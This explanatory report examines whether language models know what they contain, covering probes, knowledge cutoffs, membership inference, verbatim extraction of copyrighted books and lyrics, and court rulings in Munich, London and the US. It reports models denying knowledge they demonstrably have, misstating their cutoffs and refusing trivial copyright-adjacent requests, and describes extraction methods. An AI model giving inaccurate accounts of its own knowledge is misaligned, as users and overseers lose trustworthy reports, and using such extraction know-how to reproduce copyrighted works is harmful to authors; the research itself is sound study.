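This mechanism depends on whether the model recognises the name, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Recognition features were weakly active, apparently enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer. When the Anthropic researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

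A model's confidence can stay fairly high when its claims are wrong. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 claims about 20 people with Wikipedia articles. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that the articles supported and 83% for claims that they contradicted, although they contradicted only five.

A chatbot might make the same error with contact details. If it has seen a politician's name in thousands of articles, it might claim to know the politician's phone number and make one up, unless its privacy training led it to refuse. It could make the opposite error with Ana, whose name may be unfamiliar. That would leave "I don't know" active even if the model could complete "to book a court, call" with her number. The experiments on these features did not cover contact details, so both cases are extrapolations.

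### Facts that a model never states

A model can also fail to produce a fact that its activations show it has. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* with about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

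They then scored every answer in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. The internal score came from a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's activations. For each question and each scoring method, they calculated

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one ÷ all right–wrong pairs

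The internal score for knowledge was higher than the external scores in every model and for every type of question. On average it was 40% higher than the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the reference data. Yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer.

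For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. In some of these cases, the probe may have ranked the correct answer first by luck, or because that answer was more plausible than the model's wrong guesses. The models are also small, but Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in much stronger models, which suggests that scale has not removed the problem.

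These cases also show that repeated failures can be misleading. All thousand attempts used the same question, and if that question doesn't bring the fact out, asking it again adds almost no evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### What a correct "yes" or "no" leaves open

Even a model that judges perfectly whether it can answer a question may not know where the answer comes from. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when they put a relevant source text into the prompt. The rise is correct, because the text makes a right answer more likely, but it means P(IK) does not measure what the weights contain. A chatbot could likewise be rightly confident about a number it had just read online, an email address it had guessed from a person's name, or the plot of a novel it knew only from reviews.

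The value of a "yes" also depends on how often the model has what the user is asking for. Suppose a chatbot answers "I know" for 90% of the items it can supply and for 10% of those it can't. On trivia questions, if it can supply 90% of the answers, a "yes" is right about 99% of the time:

(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

If it can supply only one private phone number in a thousand, the same chatbot's "yes" is right less than 1% of the time:

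(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.009

If this chatbot answered "no," it would almost always be right about whether it can give Ana her number when she asks, but not necessarily about whether its weights contain the number. If the chatbot produces the number only after the line from the tennis club's page, "no" correctly describes what it can tell Ana, even though the weights contain the number.

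## Tests against known training data: can a model tell what it has read?

Ordinary training doesn't make a model record which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as often "oblivious" to their sources. They taught models to cite sources by attaching an identifier to each synthetic training document and training the models to name it. Ordinary web text has no such identifiers, so a chatbot asked "Have you read this article?" must judge by something else, such as how familiar the text seems.

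Researchers can check a model's judgement about whether it has read a passage only if they have its training data, which few developers publish. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Pythia's public data cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 come with the data for all three stages. For these models, a program can search the data to determine whether a passage is there.

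### The question that few studies ask

To test whether a model trained on a passage, a researcher can ask it, measure the probabilities it gives the passage's words, or supply the beginning and see whether it completes the rest. Researchers have often studied probabilities and completions, but they have rarely asked a model "Was this passage in your training data?" and scored the replies against a public corpus, so there is no reliable figure for how often a "yes" is right. The experiment would take little work, because Cooper and colleagues have already collected 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 comparable ones from outside it. Someone could ask the chat version of the model about each.

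For now, the best evidence on verbal answers comes from related questions, such as when a model's training data end.

### Asking for the knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data stop. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, compared the cutoffs that models stated with those that developers published. They also asked each model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death, and used an algorithm to find when its accuracy dropped sharply. Some of their results were:

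| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

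The full list has 23 models whose developers published a cutoff date. Six of them gave the published date and the other 17 gave an earlier one. GPT-OSS 120B gave September 2021, which was wrong because it could answer many questions about later events. September 2021 is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-OSS 120B may have picked up the date from text about that older model.

The measured dates have problems too. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date, so a drop in accuracy can reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge. Grok 4's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77.0% across its two drops in accuracy.

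A single cutoff date may also be the wrong kind of answer. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated separate cutoffs for different sources in the training data and found that they often differed drastically from the reported cutoff. Ai2, which develops OLMo, says this happens because a recent copy of the web still contains many old pages, and because software that removes near-duplicates can affect which version of a page survives.

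How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of news lasted until September 2023, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021. The developer's stated cutoff of December 2023 may still be correct, because it describes the training data rather than how much the model retained. A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated cutoff, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns, so the release date is the only firm limit on what the weights can contain.

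### Facts that a model says it doesn't know

Qian and colleagues also tested claims about individual facts. They were interested in tests of a model's forecasting skill on past events, which work only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. They collected 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, interest rates and other economic figures. In one prompt, they asked the model to choose the right value from a short list. In another, they listed each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess.

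To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 chose correctly for 76% of the remaining facts, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess.

Some of these guesses must have been lucky. On facts from before its measured cutoff that GPT-5 said it did not know, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts from after the cutoff. If it either knew a fact or guessed with the same 33% success, the share k that it knew is given by

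k + (1 − k) × 0.33 = 0.75, so k ≈ 0.63

On that assumption, GPT-5 had usable knowledge of nearly two thirds of the older facts it denied knowing. Its denials may still have been honest, since a model that is 75% sure of a figure could reasonably call it a guess when it has only two labels to choose from. But someone who took the denials as evidence that the weights lacked the figures would usually have been wrong.

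No simple correction works for every model. GPT-4o's denials were much more informative, because it was right on only 34% of the facts it said it didn't know, close to the 27% expected by chance. Two small Qwen models, by contrast, claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but chose correctly for only 36% to 37%.

The claims were also easy to change. When asked for a prediction, GPT-5 said in 39% of cases that it already knew the outcome. When the researchers told it to answer as if the outcome had not happened yet, that share fell to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. A developer's hidden instructions to say that it stores no personal data might similarly change what a chatbot says without changing what it can produce.

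### Membership inference

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities have a way to test for membership without asking. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a model should find text it has seen easier to predict than comparable text it hasn't. Membership inference means using such signals to decide whether a text was in the training data. The simplest signal is the loss, which for a text of n tokens is

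loss = −(1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. The test declares the text a member if its loss falls below a chosen threshold.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) points out that treating low loss as evidence that a model has seen a text produces many false positives, because a simple and predictable sentence has a low loss either way. Other tests try to correct for this. One compares the model's loss with that of a second model that did not train on the text, and another compares it with the loss on a slightly altered version. A third looks only at the least likely tokens, such as an unusual name, since these are hard to predict without having seen the text.

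For a time these tests seemed to work well. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed that much of their success could have come from the way researchers chose the texts. Most researchers had used older texts as members and texts from after the model's cutoff as non-members. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by counting words, without consulting any language model. These are its AUROC scores (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) next to those of published tests that did use a model:

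| Texts | Published test | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles about events (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The most useful words for the Wikipedia articles were years, such as 2014 and 2023. For the books, the most useful words reflected formatting changes, such as "did not" in place of "didn't". A high score on these sets is therefore no evidence that a test detects what the model has read.

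Meeus and colleagues used members and non-members from a random split of one collection and found that neither the established tests nor five newer ones did significantly better than chance on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports the same for models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but says the tests might work on some kinds of text.

One reason is that the model sees most texts about once among billions of others. Unseen texts also share wording with seen ones. Meeus and colleagues cite an average overlap of 32.5% in seven-word sequences between seen and unseen Wikipedia articles, and 76.9% for GitHub code. Removing the unseen texts that overlap most doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining unseen texts are unusual. After strict removal, counting words separated the seen and unseen code with an AUROC of 0.86.

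*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used public training data to count how often each sentence appeared. The number of copies had no clear effect on loss between one and 1,000, and only above that did loss begin to indicate whether a sentence was in the training data. For a model with a billion parameters, AUROC was 0.60 on ordinary sentences and 0.83 on famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. Larger models memorise more and might need fewer copies, but a single page from Ana's tennis club would still be very hard to detect this way.

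A chatbot's answer about whether it has read such a page is unlikely to be much better. Any sense of familiarity would have to come from the same weights, and the probabilities the model assigns to the text barely reflect whether it was trained on it. The model's activations may contain a better signal, since Gekhman and colleagues found that, for trivia, activations can contain more information than the output probabilities do. But the chatbot would also have to use that signal when it answers.

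Large collections are easier to test than single texts. Suppose a test labels as "member" 52% of the texts that a model trained on and 50% of those it didn't. The test is nearly useless for one text. But out of 10,000 independent texts, it would label about 5,200 as members if the model had trained on them and 5,000 if it hadn't, and the typical random variation is only √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A newspaper could therefore learn whether a model trained on its archive if it had comparable articles the model could not have seen.

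### Certainty about books a model has seen

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *As If We've Met Before*, report far better results for whole books. They label every book that may have been in the training data "seen", label an equal number of books published after the model's release "unseen", and fine-tune the model to tell the two groups apart from 512-word snippets. The fine-tuned model is less uncertain about the labels of books that were in its original training data, and sorting books by this uncertainty was about 90% accurate for LLaMA 7B and 92% for LLaMA 2 7B.

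The study measured the certainty of a classifier that the researchers made by fine-tuning the model. They never asked the original model anything, so despite the title, the study doesn't test whether a model can say that it recognises a book. The books also came largely from BookMIA, so the seen ones were older than the unseen ones. The classifier might therefore be uncertain about a recent suspect book because it is labelled "seen" but resembles the recent books labelled "unseen", even if the original model had read none of the books.

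A multiple-choice test comes closer to asking the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one called DE-COP, in which a model has to pick a real book passage from among three paraphrases of it. *Did GPT-4o Train on O'Reilly Books?* applies this method to programming books from the publisher O'Reilly. GPT-4o's accuracy distinguished books published before its training cutoff from later ones with an AUROC of 0.82 for paywalled passages and 0.64 for free ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and 0.55.

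This comparison is also between older and newer books, so differences in style may account for part of the result. Style would not obviously explain why GPT-4o did better on paywalled passages than on free ones. The model also only has to pick one of four passages, and it could pick correctly but still answer "no" when asked whether it had trained on the book.

### Completing text without having trained on it

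A model can complete a passage word for word without having trained on an exact copy of it, so even completion, which seems like stronger evidence than a "yes" or a low loss, doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found 50-token training passages whose second half the models produced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%.

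Many of the passages that survived had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, while others followed simple patterns, such as counting. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on data that contained only disguised or fragmentary versions of a text, and it learned to complete the text itself. A developer could deliberately use this method to train a model to recite a text, then truthfully say that, by a common definition, the text was not in the training data.

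Cooper and colleagues object that a passage with near-duplicates in the training data should count as a member, because a near-duplicate gives the model the same content. The two groups disagree more about how to define membership than about the facts. If a model completes a long and unpredictable passage, it has almost certainly trained on that content in some form. The completion doesn't show which copy it trained on, which could matter to a publisher who wants to know whether the developer used the publisher's website or someone else's quotation. For this reason, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) draws conclusions only about the passages it extracts, not about whole books.

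### Prompts that supply the text

A prompt can also reveal the answer. Cooper and colleagues told the chatbot OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had not seen, and it repeated both kinds equally often. A researcher who had tested only the seen passages could have mistaken copying for memorisation.

A prompt that supplies the answer can't test what a model has memorised, and this flaw can be harder to spot than it is in "repeat after me". One published method uses an automated search to find a prompt that makes the model output a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, the method finds a short enough prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues found that it also does so for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026,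 long after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show that Llama memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

### A valid test of extraction

Cooper and colleagues propose a test that guards against such errors. The researcher first fixes a method of prompting and a score, such as the probability that the model produces the rest of a passage. The next step is to collect control passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, and to score them in the same way. The score of the passage in question, the candidate, then gives

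p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

If none of 99 controls scores as high as the candidate, p is 1/100. If the researcher claims memorisation only when p is 1% or less, an unseen passage of the same kind will pass at most 1% of the time. With 5,000 controls, the researcher can set a limit as strict as 0.02%. In the "repeat after me" experiment, the controls score as high as the training passages, so the test does not support a claim of memorisation.

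On Wikipedia passages, the test distinguished training text from unseen text better when it required a longer continuation. OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced the next ten tokens about a quarter as often for unseen control passages as for training passages. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of training passages and 0.02% of controls. That 0.02% was one passage out of 5,000, which turned out to be in the training data.

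The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. If someone tested 10,000 unseen passages with a limit of 0.1%, about ten would pass by chance. The test also does not measure how much memorised text it misses. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the controls being a fair match, a weakness that Meeus and colleagues found in earlier work. The Wikipedia controls date from 2024 and the training passages from 2021 to 2023. If newer topics are harder for the model to predict, the controls will score too low and the test will be too easy to pass.

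The researchers also compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, after removing quotations from older works. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct* scored higher than the highest-scoring passage from the later book, even though *Killer Instinct* was certainly in the training data. For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text passed the same test. Only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, so relying on completions would have missed most of what the probabilities revealed.

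### What models reproduce without being pushed

Extraction tests usually try hard to make a model recite. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how often models do so with ordinary prompts. They used OLMo 3 32B and two models with 7 billion parameters, Comma and DFM Decoder, and searched each model's training data for every output. These are the shares of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text:

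| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied stretch |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Models rarely copied training text when prompted with ordinary sentences. With no prompt, they often copied as much as they did when given the start of a training document. OLMo 3 had the highest rate, 41.4%. Most of what the models copied without a prompt was widely repeated text, such as software licences, code and standard notices. This fits the earlier finding that models answer an inventory question with whatever is easiest to produce.

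Repetition doesn't fully explain this copying. When Barmina and colleagues counted only stretches that occur once in the training data, Comma still copied slightly more often without a prompt (6.6%) than when given the start of a document (5.1%). A model can therefore reproduce a text that appeared only once in its training data, although nobody can predict which one.

When the researchers gave the models the start of a document, the models reproduced its true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of the long copied stretches came from other documents. A publisher who checks only whether a model completes one particular article would miss this copying.

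These models had no chat training, which could make copying either more or less common. Barmina and colleagues also didn't test prompts that mention a document's title or author without quoting its text, which is how most people would ask a chatbot about a book.

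## Copyrighted books and lyrics: what is found in models and what courts decided

A model can sometimes reproduce a work's text when the prompt names the work without quoting it. In a German lawsuit over nine songs, lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics by title and received recognisable versions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics. Songs are short, though, and famous lyrics appear on many websites. The best evidence on whole books comes from researchers who had the weights and prompted models with text from the books.

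### Measuring a whole book

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

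The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each passage served as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They ran the true text through the model once, without having it generate anything, and multiplied the probabilities it gave the target tokens to get p, the chance that the model would write the target exactly. They assumed that the software picks each token at random from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, so p is zero if any target token falls outside those 40.

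The researchers counted a target as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token over 50 tokens. As a control, they ran the same procedure on novels from 2025, which Llama 3.1 cannot have seen. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came close to the threshold. The most likely of the roughly 62,000 other targets had a probability less than a trillionth of the threshold. So a passage that meets the threshold is almost certainly memorised, and the method probably misses much memorised text.

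### From a probability to a number of attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of producing the passage, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. Llama 1 30B gave one passage of *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35.2%, so

expected attempts = 1 ÷ 0.352 ≈ 2.84

and the chance of seeing the passage at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.352)³, or about 73%. For a passage at the 0.1% threshold, the expected number is 1,000. Even then, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 37% chance of never seeing it, and nothing would mark the right reply among the wrong ones. But if a million users entered the same opening, about 1,000 of them would see the passage.

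The number of attempts also depends on how the software picks tokens. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and follows whichever is most likely overall. The researchers report that it can often produce a near-exact version of a passage around the threshold in a single try. So 1/p is the expected number of attempts with random sampling, and a better method may need far fewer with the same weights.

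### Most books hardly at all, a few almost entirely

To describe a whole book, the researchers calculated its coverage, the share of its text that falls inside at least one target with a probability above a chosen level. The table gives coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim* in three models, all trained on both books:

| Model | Book | p of at least 1% | p of at least 10% | p of at least 50% |
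|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

*Sandman Slim* is the more typical book, since most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in the two Llama models in the table, even at the 0.1% threshold. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but that average hides exceptions such as George Orwell's *1984*, effectively all of which the model had memorised.

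Models of similar size can also memorise different amounts of the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. Larger models generally memorise more, and newer Llama models more than older ones of the same size, but neither pattern holds for every book. For example, Pythia 12B has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% threshold than a Llama model almost six times its size.

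Some of the low figures are due to short prompts. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. But some sections of other books were not extracted at any prompt length tested.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages will not apply to current models. Researchers have also obtained near-verbatim book text from commercial models.

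Given these results, a general statement about what a model stores is a poor guide to whether it stores a particular book. If a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 70B always replied, "I don't store copies of books," it would be roughly right about most of the 200 titles and badly wrong about *Harry Potter*, and users couldn't tell from the reply which case applied.

### What chatbots say when asked

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to ask a chatbot whether it can recite each of the 200 books and compare its answers with the coverage figures. Those figures come from models without chat training, which continue a text and do not answer questions about themselves. The documented chatbot replies answer narrower questions.

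When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a single word at a given place in a book, some OpenAI and Gemini models refused, mostly on copyright grounds. One word would hardly infringe copyright, so the most likely explanation is that the models learned in training to refuse requests about copyrighted text in general. OpenAI told the Munich court that it adjusts its models' weights after the initial training to prevent unwanted outputs, and described many other measures aimed partly at stopping its models from generating text that matches their training data. With these measures, ChatGPT might refuse to recite a book whether or not its weights contain it.

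The Munich judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), describes how lawyers for GEMA, the German society that manages songwriters' rights, got song lyrics from ChatGPT with GPT-4 and from custom assistants built on GPT-4o. The lawyers asked for a song's lyrics by title, then asked who wrote it, then asked for the chorus and the first and second verses. The chatbots did not search the web, so the lyrics didn't come from a page they had just read.

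None of these questions was about whether the model contained the lyrics. However, GEMA's lawyers had written instructions for the custom assistants that described the chatbot as an expert who knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely. This was untrue, since nearly all the outputs differed from the originals in places. An assistant with these instructions would probably say that it knew any song a user named, even one that its weights did not contain.

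The instructions could have made the assistants more willing to recite, or to invent lines they couldn't recall. But the instructions contained no lyrics, so they can't explain verses that match the originals. They could, however, have been enough to make an assistant answer "yes" when asked whether it contained the lyrics, so a matching recitation is much better evidence than that answer.

### Munich: lyrics in the weights

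OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the nine songs, but argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect patterns learned from the data as a whole. It said that nobody could point to a set of parameters that embodied a given song. It also said that the probability of a sequence of words arises only when a model processes a prompt, which would mean that the user's prompt creates the lyrics.

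OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by trying prompts repeatedly and by casting the assistants as experts. To show how a user can steer a chatbot, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as multiplying six by six or naming a goalkeeper. Together, the answers made lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because the riddle had led the chatbot to the lyrics word by word, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

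LG München I found as a fact that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the songs were in the training data, simple prompts had produced recognisable versions, and the texts were too long and complex for chance to explain the match. The court did not run the controls that a careful extraction test requires, such as similar songs that the models could not have seen. Controls would probably not have changed the finding, since the models produced whole verses when given only a title as a cue.

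The legal step was more contentious. European law gives authors control over reproduction in any form, and German courts count as a reproduction any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible, even if this requires equipment. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it discards much of the original recording, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. It held that a model contains a reproduction if it can generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics, and that nobody needs to isolate the part of the model that holds a song.

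The judges also rejected OpenAI's main statutory defence. German law permits some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

OpenAI appealed, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the case as still under appeal in August 2026. On 31 July 2026, the same court extended its reasoning to music when it ruled against Suno, the maker of a song generator, in another case brought by GEMA. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the court inferred memorisation because short, open-ended prompts had largely reconstructed the works. That ruling is not yet final either, according to CMS, a law firm that tracks such cases.

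### London: a copy that nobody said was there

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, and many commentators contrasted the two rulings. Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty dropped part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

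Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* notes that Getty did not argue that the weights contained its photographs. Getty argued that they did not have to, because making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had made them in the UK. The judge disagreed, holding that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025). According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the weights had, on the evidence, never contained or stored a copy.

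The two courts reached opposite results, but on different questions. In Munich, the parties disputed whether the works were in the weights and produced matching outputs, while in London neither side claimed that the weights held a photograph. The London ruling is therefore weak evidence about what image models retain, and even weaker evidence about language models. It does not prevent a future claimant from showing that a particular model holds a particular work.

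Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. If it wins on that ground, a model could infringe without containing any of Getty's works, and what the weights hold would matter less in such cases.

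### The United States: rulings about training

American courts have mostly dealt with the copies developers make to train a model. In 2025 two judges, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that such copying can be fair use, meaning use the law allows without permission. A third ruled against Ross, a start-up that trained a legal research tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. An appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2026, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

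None of these decisions settles whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work it has memorised, and Lemley and Cooper found that no US court had yet decided the question. Judges have, however, rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work, or adaptation, of everything it trained on.

The case against Meta shows that findings about memorisation can depend on the test. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) contrasts it with the German ruling, because an expert in the American case obtained no more than fifty words from any model. The study of 200 books, however, found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, though it found little memorisation of most of the plaintiffs' other books. The expert's result and the study's can both be correct, because a 50-token target is only about 38 words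 long, and a model can have memorised many such passages without producing a long stretch at once.

This unevenness makes it hard to bring one lawsuit for all authors, since each would have to show what a given model retained of a given book. For each of the few heavily memorised books, a US court that found infringement could award damages of up to $150,000 and order infringing copies destroyed. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download of its weights might count as distributing the book. The researchers estimate a million downloads, which they consider conservative.

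### Must a copy be easy to get out?

Lemley and Cooper, who both worked on the study of 200 books, expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model would contain a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They expect this partly because the copyright statute does not say whether an object that might or might not output a work is a copy of it, and because earlier technologies gave the same output every time.

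According to the newsletter Writers Bloc, they reject comparing a model to a database, to a Chicago garden that a court found too changeable to count as fixed, or to Microsoft Word, which in a sense contains the ingredients of every book.

The test is easy to apply at the extremes. Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter*, which the researchers extracted using about 100 lines of standard code and the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", but not a copy of *Sandman Slim*. *Beloved* is harder to classify because the model outputs most of it only for someone who already has long stretches of the book to use as prompts, and few people would go to that trouble to pirate a novel.

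Lemley and Cooper predict what courts will do under current law. They call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley disclosed that he had represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including the one against Meta, and had no clients as of July 2026.

One objection to a functional test is that the difficulty of extraction depends on the method used as well as the weights. Beam search can extract in one attempt text that random sampling would take hundreds of attempts to produce. Under such a test, a model might become a copy when someone published a better extraction method, even though its parameters had not changed.

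It is also unclear whether a court should test the weights or the product. Refusal training and output filters can make it much harder to extract text from a chatbot while the text remains in the weights. If courts test the product, a developer could end the infringement without removing the book from the weights. For a model that anyone can download, a filter would make little difference, because users can run the weights without it.

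Cooper and Grimmelmann instead argue that if a model can output a memorised text, its parameters must already encode that text, because it has nowhere else to come from. On their view, extraction reveals a copy that already exists. Cooper co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible if one describes where the text is and the other predicts when judges will impose liability for it.

The Munich court took a view closer to that of Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose essay it cited. It treated GEMA's simple prompts as proof that the models had memorised the lyrics, but said that a finding of memorisation did not require simple prompts. The court did consider ease of extraction when deciding who was responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes an output with elaborate prompts may be responsible for it, but GEMA's lawyers had not used such prompts.

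Another objection is that all of this relies too heavily on the technical term "memorisation". *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes "substantial conceptual ambiguity" about how memorisation relates to copying in law. Computer scientists may count 50 matching tokens as memorised, but a judge has to ask whether those tokens include enough of what the author created. A long Bible quotation in a modern book could count as memorised without meeting the legal test, because the book's author didn't write it.

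Cooper and Grimmelmann's account seems better for the narrower question of what the weights contain, because training a chatbot not to output a text does not remove it from the weights. The functional test may still be a sensible way to decide who owes damages.

### What the courts accepted as evidence

The Munich judges compared the lyrics with the outputs and relied on published research to interpret the match. They added that where the training data are unknown, experts can instead measure how certain a model is of each token. In their reasons for finding memorisation, they cited no statement by ChatGPT about its own contents. The custom assistants' instructions did include a claim that the chatbot knew all lyrics, but this claim came up only because OpenAI said it had distorted the test.

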